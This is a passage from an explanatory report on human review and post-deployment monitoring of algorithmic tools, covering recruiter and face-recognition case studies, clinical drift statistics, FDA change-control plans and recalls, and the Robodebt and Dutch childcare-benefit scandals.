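Kaya and Bogers studied working recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job portal that employs Kaya. For each vacancy, a program recommends 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can look at this list before searching the database by hand, or skip it. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025 and divided women's chance of being chosen by men's. A ratio below 1 means that women were chosen at a lower rate than men.

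| How candidates were chosen | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the program's list, with no review | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |
| Of these, candidates taken from the list | 0.791 |
| Of these, candidates found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters who reviewed the list made it more balanced, but their choices from it were still less balanced than those of recruiters who ignored it. The tool and recruiters together produced a more balanced result because the recruiters then found other candidates themselves. If Jobindex had limited them to accepting or rejecting the program's suggestions, this gain would probably have disappeared. A reviewer who can look beyond the tool's output has more power to intervene than one who can only accept or reject it.

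The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how hard a vacancy looked or which industry it was in, so the vacancies in the two groups differed, which could explain some of the gap between 0.813 and 0.854. The ratio also measures balance, not the candidates' quality, and Jobindex doesn't know who was eventually hired. Still, the study shows reviewers correcting a real tool over more than two years, which a ten-table experiment can't show.

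### A match treated as an identification

In October 2018, someone stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The police sent a blurry still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition software matched it to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. The result came with a warning that it was only an investigative lead and not a positive identification. A detective put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who hadn't seen the theft but had watched the video. She picked Williams. Police arrested him at home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. He hadn't committed the theft, and prosecutors dropped the case.

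This formally counted as human review. The detective had the power to stop and had been told how much weight to give the match, and a second person, the contractor, had apparently confirmed it. But she was only repeating the software's comparison. The program had searched a large database for someone who looked like the man in the still, and she then had to pick the man in a six-person line-up who looked most like him. A false match is hard to catch by looking at the face again, because the software returned it for its resemblance. Asking where Williams had been on the day of the theft would have tested the match against evidence other than his appearance.

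Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in 2024. It paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face-recognition result alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one. The line-up rule matters more, since the detective could truthfully have said that he had a witness as well as a face-recognition result.

### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer who relies on a tool for long enough may become worse at the underlying task. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors at four Polish centres found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced. Afterwards, in colonoscopies done without AI, they found one in 22.4%. Bengio and colleagues cite this study and describe clinicians' ability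 to detect tumours without AI as about 6% lower a few months after they began using it. The drop is six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

In this observational study, Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods without randomly assigning patients to examinations with or without AI. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who seemed more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find, and the rate would have fallen without any loss of skill. The doctors may also have been busier in the second period. The margin of error is wide, from about 1.6 to 10.5 points. Skill loss is a plausible explanation, but one study can't establish it or show how long the loss lasts.

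If the effect is real, it weakens review slowly and is hard to see, because a doctor's results with the tool may stay good while the doctor's ability to notice its mistakes declines. The hospital would find out when the tool failed or was switched off, when it would most need the doctor's own judgement. A hospital could guard against this by having doctors do some examinations without AI and tracking their results.

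### Green's critique and the replies to it

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks rules like Article 14 can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that an agency can answer its critics by pointing to an official who is nominally free to overrule the algorithm, which makes a flawed tool look more legitimate. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official instead of its own decision to buy the tool. Gaube and colleagues share part of this worry, warning of an "illusion of human control" where overseers have the responsibility but not the means to prevent harm.

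Green would keep human reviewers, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. Article 14 falls short of that standard because it requires that people be able to override a system but doesn't require anyone to measure how often they do so correctly. The Williams case also fits his argument, since the warning on the match did more to protect the software's reputation than to protect Williams.

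People who are more hopeful about review reply that most of the failures come from badly organised work, which employers can fix. Better interfaces are the most tested fix, and the results are mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing an explanation or a confidence level made no clear difference on average. Another approach is to hide an output when the tool is likely to be wrong, so that the reviewer decides alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this helped overall but increased false negatives, meaning that clinicians missed more real cases. Perhaps they took a missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong.

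A second reply is to plant test errors among the real outputs. Airport security does something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows supervisors who is missing them. Beck and colleagues suggest scattering planted errors through a review task but leave it to others to test the idea. In a hospital, the software would have to reveal that an alarm was planted before a nurse left a sick patient to respond to it.

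The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is mostly indirect. Beck and colleagues cite an experiment in which people stuck more closely to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. In their own study, workers who spent longer were more accurate, but only after adjusting for other differences between them. Limits are also expensive. Reviewing 1,000 outputs at two minutes each takes about 33 hours, a full working day for four people, and a company whose competitors don't limit workloads will be tempted to do the same.

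The effect of an independent second reading depends on whether both readers must object to overturn an output or either one can. If both must object, with c = 40% and f = 3%, they catch only 16% of errors but wrongly overturn just 0.09% of correct outputs. For a tool with a 2% error rate, this leaves about 18 errors per 1,000 outputs, compared with 20 without review. If either reader can overturn an output, the total rises to 65.

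The AI Act's rule for biometric matches is of the second kind, since either reviewer can block a match by refusing to confirm it. Requiring both to confirm loses more true matches, but only 36% of false ones get through, compared with 60% when one person reviews them. This is a sensible trade when a false match can lead to an arrest. All these figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently. If both have seen the same suggestion, they may make the same mistake, and Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between such reviewers can make their work look better than it is.

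Breast screening offers the best test of second readings. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) reported on a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women in which software first scored the scans of half the women. One radiologist then read most of those scans, and two read those the software scored as highest risk. This group had 44% fewer readings than the other half, and at least as many cancers were detected. A second reading may therefore be useful mainly in doubtful cases, at least where the software is good at identifying them. But the radiologists could see the software's score, so the trial didn't test fully independent review.

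Green's demand for evidence is reasonable, and a hospital could partly meet it by giving its reviewers old cases with known outcomes and measuring c and f. But errors are again too rare for a precise estimate. A thousand cases from a tool with a 2% error rate contain only about 20 errors, and if the reviewers catch 8 of them, the true value of c could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The hospital could add more errors to make the estimate more precise, but people find errors more easily when errors are common, so the reviewers would probably catch a larger share in the test than on the ward.

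## Monitoring a tool in use

A tool that passed its tests can get worse without anyone changing its code, because the patients, the equipment or medical practice change. Staff who see one patient at a time can't easily notice this, so someone has to look at many cases together. The records they need are kept in several places.

### From input to report

For a sepsis alert, the information passes through six stages.

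| Stage | What it contains | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Input log | The vital signs and test results the tool received, and when | The hospital |
| Output log | The score, threshold, model version and time of any alarm | The hospital, often in the developer's software |
| Action taken | Whether a nurse examined the patient, and any treatment | The hospital, partly in written notes |
| True outcome | Whether the patient had sepsis, and when it began | The hospital, once someone has reviewed the case |
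| Comparison | Counts of hits, misses and false alarms | The hospital's analysts, if it has any |
| Report | Performance figures and suspected faults | The developer, and sometimes the regulator |

Monitoring records can have gaps at any stage. Solozobov notes that when a system applies fixed rules to a model's scores, separate subsystems may log the scores and the rules in different formats and keep them for different lengths of time. He also wants a record of every human override, but concedes that such a record can't show whether the person considered the decision or acted by reflex.

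The true outcome is usually the hardest part to get. A hospital soon learns whether an alarm was right, because someone examines the patient, but nobody looks for the patients the tool missed. A hospital that checks only its alarms can calculate their positive predictive value but not the tool's sensitivity. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, the tool raised no alarm for 8,860, of whom 40 were ill. An analyst who checked 500 of those unflagged records at random would find about two missed cases.

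The developer knows how the model works and may hear of the same fault from several customers, but often can't see which patients fell ill. The hospital knows its own patients but not how the tool performs elsewhere. The regulator has the company's original test results, if the tool needed approval, and any problems reported since. The information is even more scattered for face searches like the one that led to Robert Williams's wrongful arrest. To calculate how often they go wrong, someone would have to combine the records of the state police who run them, the detectives who act on them and the prosecutors. A developer who has published a tool's weights can't even see the inputs people give it.

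Gaube and colleagues suggest making named people responsible for combining the findings from monitoring. In their example, a hospital uses software to find bleeding in head scans. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, a clinical safety officer watches for drift, and the hospital sets up a way for the senior radiologist and frontline staff to communicate.

### Two kinds of drift

Drift is a change in the data, or in their relation to the outcome, that makes a tool less accurate than when it was tested. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, treat these two changes separately. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their meaning doesn't. For example, a new cancer ward may bring in older patients, while a given set of readings still carries the same risk of sepsis. In concept drift, the inputs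 look the same but their relation to the outcome changes. If doctors start giving antibiotics earlier under a new guideline, patients with the same readings will develop sepsis less often. (Dolin and colleagues also describe label shift, in which the outcome itself becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons.)

The population stability index, which lenders use to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people a credit score was built on, measures changed inputs. An analyst sorts patients into bins and compares each bin's share now, a, with its share when the hospital tested the tool, b:

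PSI = sum over bins of (a − b) · ln(a / b)

Suppose a hospital's patients have become older.

| Age | Share at testing (b) | Share now (a) | (a − b) · ln(a / b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 30% | 20% | 0.0405 |
| 34 to 69 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Over 69 | 30% | 40% | 0.0288 |
| Total | | | 0.0693 |

A bin adds to the total whether its share rises or falls, because the two factors always have the same sign. By convention, a total below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 a large change, so this hospital would probably do nothing. But the sepsis model that Tuttle and colleagues tested was much less specific in older patients. At the rates they found, replacing 100 sepsis-free patients under 34 with 100 sepsis-free patients over 69 adds about 31 false alarms.

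The index can also suggest a change when there has been none. With ten bins and only 50 recent patients, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18.

The index can miss concept drift completely because its formula doesn't include outcomes. After the antibiotic guideline, the patients' ages and temperatures might be distributed exactly as before, so the index would be zero even though a smaller share of the alarms was correct. Calculating the index on the tool's scores instead doesn't help, because the same inputs produce the same scores.

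Dolin and colleagues therefore propose testing for a change in the data and then, separately, for a fall in performance larger than a margin the hospital sets in advance. If performance falls that far, the hospital looks for the group of patients in which the errors are concentrated. Identifying errors requires confirmed outcomes, which are often late, expensive or missing. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect and correct declines in performance, concludes that checks based on accuracy suit periodic audits better than real-time monitoring.

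### How long it takes to notice

Suppose an alert's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% at a hospital that confirms five cases of sepsis a week. The hospital wants at most a 5% chance of a false warning if nothing has changed, counting apparent changes in either direction, and an 80% chance of catching the fall. The number of confirmed cases it needs is approximately

n = ((1.96 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

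where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. This comes to about 137 cases, or 27 weeks. In that time the alert will miss about 14 more patients than it would have before, and one time in five the hospital won't detect the fall even then. The calculation also assumes that the hospital knew the original 80% exactly. If it has to estimate both figures from samples of equal size, it needs about 293 cases from each period.

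Many hospitals would wait longer. Each of the two critical access hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study would need more than a year to collect 137 cases. Under the EU's AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. A hospital that kept them for only six months would begin deleting its earliest logs about a week before the 27-week check finished.

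A hospital could check the figures every week, but each check adds another chance of a false warning unless the statistical method accounts for repeated checks. A hospital that runs one such test on each of 20 sound tools should expect one false warning. A tool's accuracy also fluctuates. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUROC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but varied between 0.66 and 0.74 during that time. Someone who saw only the worst stretch might have concluded that the tool was failing.

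Pooling cases from several hospitals reveals a problem faster, provided that all the hospitals have the same problem. The table assumes that each hospital confirms five cases a week and that the tool's sensitivity starts at 80%.

| What happens | Sensitivity afterwards, all cases together | Cases needed | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital alone, falls to 70% | 70% | 137 | 27 |
| One hospital alone, falls to 75% | 75% | 528 | 106 |
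| Ten hospitals pooled, all fall to 70% | 70% | 137 | 3 |
| Ten hospitals pooled, one falls to 70% | 79% | about 12,700 | 254 |

If a developer's update makes the alert worse everywhere, the ten hospitals will find out in three weeks. If one hospital replaces its blood analysers and its alert gets worse, the pooled figure barely moves, and the group would need almost five years to detect a change that the hospital would have found in 27 weeks using only its own data. Dolin and colleagues warn of the same problem within a single hospital, where a good average can hide a decline among one group of patients.

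Some warning signs are visible before outcomes are confirmed. Solozobov suggests watching how often staff override a tool and how long they take to decide. If nurses normally dismiss 86% of alarms and begin to dismiss 95%, a manager could see the change within days. The nurses might only be tired of the alarms, which is also useful to know.

### When an alert prevents what it predicts

When an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, it looks less accurate than it is, because the prevented cases are counted as false alarms. In the earlier example, 200 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment, and the alert flags 160 of them. If early treatment prevents sepsis in half of those 160, the hospital records only 120 cases, of which the alert flagged 80 and missed 40. The alert's apparent sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and the share of its 1,140 alarms that look correct falls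 from 14% to 7%. An analyst who relied on these figures might recommend switching off the alert, even though it had helped prevent 80 cases of sepsis.

Retraining the model on these records would make things worse unless the model takes treatment into account. The flagged patients who stayed well did so because nurses treated them, but the model would learn that patients with those readings are fairly safe. It would then give similar patients lower scores, and some of them wouldn't set off an alarm.

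Live use can also make a tool look more accurate than it is, because an alarm can prompt orders that count towards the definition of sepsis. We have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes a related feedback loop, in which a model uses the frequency of vital-sign checks as an input, so a worried nurse who checks a patient more often can raise the score.

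A randomised trial can solve the problem, but comparing death rates before and after a launch can't, because much else in a hospital changes over the same period. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models* cites one such trial, CONCERN, in which an early warning system cut deaths by 35.6%, but describes the result as preliminary. Few hospitals could run a trial for every tool, let alone repeat it each year. A silent run before launch gives a clean baseline, but only until staff start to see the alarms. After that, a hospital could withhold a small random share of alarms for comparison, which might be acceptable for a tool that predicts missed appointments but would be hard to defend for a sepsis tool.

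At a minimum, the hospital should record the time of every alarm and treatment, so that analysts can distinguish patients treated after an alarm from those treated before it. This keeps analysts from counting every treated patient who stayed well as a false alarm, though it doesn't show what would have happened without treatment.

### What hospitals do

The best figures on monitoring come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic records. Of these, 79% had evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, and 58% had done so for all or most. Another 18% answered "don't know", so only about 3% reported no monitoring. The survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information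 technology, so "don't know" is not much more reassuring than "no".

Hospitals with fewer resources did less monitoring. Among members of multi-hospital systems, 62% monitored all or most of their models, compared with 38% of independent hospitals and 47% of critical access hospitals.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models run outside the records system. They reported that 53.3% of these hospitals monitored most or all of their models, and that 32.6% neither checked most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after launch.

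Both sets of figures probably overstate how much monitoring hospitals do. Only about half of those invited took part, and they reported on themselves. The question covered "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a single check a month after launch would count, and it didn't cover whether anyone could detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity. About three-quarters of the hospitals said that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating models, which may mean that oversight is thorough or that each group assumes another is doing the work.

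Developers seem to plan for monitoring even less often. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

### The FDA's request and what followed

In September 2025, the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that the usual evaluations, on past data or fixed benchmarks, are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked what should trigger a closer look at a device, how companies respond when performance declines, and what makes monitoring difficult. The agency was particularly interested in methods already in use on a large scale. It said the request was for discussion only and proposed no change in policy.

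A year later, it has not led to any binding requirement. In January 2026, the FDA issued the guidance on decision-support software described earlier and new guidance on wearables. *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" On Clinical Decision Support Software And Wearable Products* (2026), a law firm commentary on Mondaq, predicts that the changes will let more AI software reach doctors without FDA review. It also reports that Commissioner Makary promised a more deregulatory approach to AI and stressed monitoring after release.

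In August, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about such a device's benefits and risks before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The FDA's introductory page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, again says that this is not policy. RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that the paper has drawn more than 500 comments.

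The FDA's main document on how predictive tools such as sepsis alerts perform after release is still the draft guidance of January 2025. The agency made finishing it a priority for the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

Relying more on monitoring is reasonable only where the monitoring works. A company that sells to large hospital systems with their own analysts might detect a decline in its tool's performance within weeks. If it sells mostly to independent hospitals instead, fewer than four in ten of those customers may be checking most of their models.

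### Incident reports and public registers

In the United States, makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals have narrower duties, and individual doctors can report voluntarily. This system works reasonably well when a pump breaks, but less well when a sepsis alert becomes less accurate. With five sepsis cases a week, an alert with 80% sensitivity misses one patient a week. If its sensitivity falls to 70%, it misses three every two weeks. The extra missed patients look like the others, so a nurse has no particular reason to blame the software for any one of them. A research team, rather than the reporting system, exposed the weaknesses of Epic's first sepsis model.

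Incident reports are most complete for sudden, visible faults and least complete for drift. They also don't include the number of patients exposed to the tool, so ten reports could mean a serious problem if a thousand patients were exposed, and very little if a million were. Makers of programs that Congress exempted from device regulation don't have to file these reports. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but someone must still connect the harm to the tool.

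Public registers let outsiders find out that a tool exists. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with people directly. Police forces and local councils can publish such records too, but don't have to. Under the AI Act, public authorities will have to register their use of systems on the high-risk list, but police and border agencies will do so in a section closed to the public. The gaps are therefore largest for tools such as face recognition, whose subjects are least likely to know the tools are in use.

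A register doesn't show whether it is complete, since a missing entry may mean that an agency has no tool or that it never filed the record. An auditor could check by comparing the entries with the agency's software contracts. Even a complete register would mostly describe what each tool is for and who runs it. A journalist or opposition politician could use it to ask for error rates, but the agency could provide them only if it had measured them.

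### Small hospitals and shared monitoring

Monitoring costs a small hospital nearly as much as a large one, because both need someone to maintain the logs, define a case and review records. If each review takes 15 minutes, one person would need 125 hours, or about three weeks, to check 500 unflagged patients and find roughly two missed cases. Healthcare Dive lists the work of managing and continually checking AI tools as one obstacle to adopting them. Researchers who studied the 2023 survey warned of a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which well-funded hospitals can evaluate their models and other hospitals have to trust theirs (Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*).

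A shared service could do much of the analysis. Each hospital would send weekly counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences, and the number of patients in each bin of the stability index. The service wouldn't need names or full records, although very small counts might still identify someone in a small town. All the hospitals would have to use the same definition of sepsis, and the service would have to show each hospital's results separately as well as the total.

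Companies that sell electronic records systems are well placed to run such a service because their software is already installed in hospitals. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their records company. But the company would then be evaluating its own product, as Epic did with its first sepsis model. A university or hospital association would have less reason to rate the model favorably, though it would need the records company to share the output logs.

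Even if it pools its data with other hospitals, a small hospital with about two confirmed cases a week will still need more than a year to detect a ten-point fall that affects only its own alert. But it can cheaply check each day whether laboratory results are arriving, whether they are in the right units and whether the number of alarms is normal. These checks can catch a broken data feed before the first missed patient has a confirmed diagnosis. A shared service is worth paying for mainly because it can find faults common to all its members, which no small hospital could find quickly by itself.

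## Correcting and withdrawing a tool

When monitoring shows that a sepsis alert has become less accurate, the hospital can do anything from changing one number to switching the alert off. Stronger remedies usually need more people to agree, and they take longer. The times below are rough and assume that someone has already noticed the fault.

| Remedy | Who can order it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
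| Changed threshold | The hospital, if the software allows it | Hours or days, plus testing |
| Retrained model | The developer, or the hospital if the product allows local retraining | Months |
| Narrower use | The hospital, or the developer by changing the instructions | Days for a hospital policy, longer for new instructions |
| Suspension | The hospital, a court, or the developer if it runs the software | Minutes, if staff have something to use instead |
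| Recall | Usually the developer, sometimes a regulator | Days to announce, months or years to finish |
| Legal ban | A legislature, or a regulator with that power | Months or years |

Changing the alert threshold trades missed cases against false alarms, so it suits a tool that still ranks patients well. It couldn't have fixed Epic's first sepsis model, which ranked patients so poorly in Michigan that a lower threshold would mostly have added false alarms. Retraining can improve the ranking, but someone has to collect recent cases and test the result. At Mass General Brigham, the silent test alone took more than five months. Limiting where the tool is used is often quicker. Mass General Brigham's model worked much better in emergency departments than in intensive care, so a hospital with similar results could keep the alert on in emergency departments and turn it off in intensive care.

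Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, deployers who have reason to think a tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights will have to suspend it and tell its developer and the authorities. In a recall, the company removes a product or corrects it where it is, so a software recall may just be a patch. Most US recalls are voluntary, though the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death.

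A ban can cover every product of a kind, including ones that nobody has built yet. In 2019, San Francisco took about four months to ban its own police from using face recognition. The EU took almost four years, from the first draft of the AI Act to February 2025, to outlaw building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. Neither a recall nor a ban can retrieve published weights, but a ban can make it illegal to use them.

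### Updates agreed in advance

A US company that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to apply to the FDA again, so a better model may sit unused for months. In December 2022, Congress allowed companies to include a predetermined change control plan in their applications. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the updates it describes without applying again. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August of that year. Plans are optional, as agency staff explained to companies in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

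A plan has three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed tool should reach.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks fixed beforehand.
3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and how the company will reduce the risks.

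The December 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance gives invented examples of updates that a plan covers and updates that it doesn't.

| Planned update | No new application | New application |
|---|---|---|
| An intensive-care alarm gives fewer false alarms without losing much sensitivity | The retrained model passes the planned tests | The company also wants to claim that the alarm predicts trouble before it starts |
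| Skin-lesion software runs on more phones and tablets | Two new phones have cameras that meet the minimum specification | The company wants to use a heat-sensing camera, or to sell a version to patients |
| Ventilator software gives better advice for one group of patients | The company retrains and tests it as planned | The company has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the plan |

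In the last example, the plan covered the change, but the company couldn't follow the agreed method. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) confirms that the August 2025 edition still requires a new application for deviations from the plan and for changes it doesn't cover.

A plan should speed up corrections a company can foresee, such as retraining on data from recent patients after drift. It helps much less with a fault nobody expected, because the company won't have described the remedy or agreed how to test it.

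Under a plan, the FDA reviews the test method once, before the results exist, and the company then decides whether each update passes. The FDA doesn't intend to review those updates later, even if the company applies to change something else. The wording of the pass mark therefore matters a lot. Suppose the plan lets each update lower sensitivity by up to two percentage points. If the company compared each version only with the one before, five passing updates could lower an alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 70%. In the FDA's example, the company compares each version with the original, so the total loss can't exceed two points, apart from errors in the tests.

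With a pass mark like that and fresh test data from several hospitals, the plan seems a reasonable trade. It is harder to defend for models that update themselves automatically, which the FDA will consider but regards as more complex. Versions tuned separately to each hospital are also worrying, because a fault in one may not show up anywhere else. The FDA's suggested questions for companies include whether they will have criteria for rolling back an update, but only "if applicable". Rolling back is probably the fastest way to fix a bad update, so it would make sense to expect these criteria in almost every plan.

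### Recalls of AI devices

Some faults lead to recalls. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (JAMA Health Forum), Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these events.

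Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices that took the 510(k) route. The 43.4% is a share of recalls; about 3.4% of the devices had a recall within one year and 8.2% within five. At the end of the study, 108 of the recall events remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

Devices whose public FDA summaries reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. If companies recalled 3% of the devices with reported validation, for example, they would recall about 8% of the others. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls.

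The study can't show that missing validation caused the recalls. A company may have tested a device without the public summary mentioning it, and a company that skips validation may be careless in other ways. Lee and colleagues also didn't adjust for how many copies of a device were in use, and a device used in a thousand hospitals has more chances to reveal a fault than one used in ten hospitals. Some recalls may have had little to do with AI, since 27 of the events concerned physical or biochemical hazards. A recall also happens only if someone notices a problem, so a faulty tool that is badly monitored may never be recalled.

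A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It counted 43 recalled devices among 903, with a median of 458 days from authorisation to recall. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times as high at any given time, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data fit both no difference and a large one. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers in the earlier JAMA Health Forum study.

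Lee and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, or giving devices time-limited clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data. Time-limited clearances are attractive whatever the reason for the recalls, because the company would have to justify keeping its tool on sale. At present, a cleared tool stays on sale until someone makes a case against it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. It used no machine learning, and anyone could have checked its central calculation by hand, but the government took years to stop it. The account below largely follows the overview by the Royal Commission into the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

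Welfare payments in Australia depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, with what people had declared. If the figures differed, it told the person to explain why online. If the person didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

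Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 evenly over all 26 fortnights, which gives A$500 in each. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150 (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), the software would calculate an overpayment of A$175 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student would be charged A$2,275, plus a 10% penalty, despite owing nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits have incomes that vary.

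Averaging and data matching were both in use before Robodebt. Back then, staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the person and asked employers for details if necessary. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from its first three financial years alone, and people had to disprove debts that could be five years old. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

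Officials and ministers had plenty of warnings.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services doubted that averaging complied with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new law was necessary |
| 2015 | In pilots, only about 40% of people made contact | The full online launch went ahead in September 2016 without a proper evaluation |
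| December 2016 and January 2017 | The press reported many false debts, and a welfare organisation explained the error to the minister | Ministers attacked the critics and claimed that the system hadn't changed |
| During the scheme | Tribunal members cancelled debts that rested on averaging alone | The department dealt with those cases and otherwise ignored the decisions |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Nobody finalised the advice or acted on it |
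| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no legal basis for a debt that a woman was challenging in court | The department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case, and sought further advice |

An outside investigation helped the scheme survive. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, but his report did not address whether averaging was lawful. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that averaging was lawful.

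The court challenges ended the scheme. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income couldn't prove a debt without other evidence. The government settled a second case, in which the Federal Court made a declaration to the same effect, and on 19 November it announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. The announcement came about five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the false debts were widely reported.

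The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The scheme affected more than 440,000 people (The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme*). In September 2025, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring the total cost to about A$2.4 billion (TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*). The budget package that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

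The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. TRT World reports that the commission also linked the scheme to at least three suicides. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear way to challenge automated decisions and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could check them. Publication might have helped a great deal, because the error was obvious to anyone who saw the formula. The commission also proposed a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, but not to stop them. This is a significant gap, given how many people had already identified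 the problem.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and often demanded that they repay years of childcare benefits over minor errors. A self-learning risk model helped choose which applications officials would check, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry.

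The Dutch risk model was harder to understand than Robodebt's averaging, and officials did review the cases it selected. But under the authority's reading of the law, which the highest administrative court accepted until 2019, a small mistake could cost a family the whole benefit. Ending the use of averaging stopped Robodebt's false debts, whereas switching off the Dutch model would have made the selection fairer without changing the harsh rule for families that officials still checked.

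### Why a working off switch isn't enough

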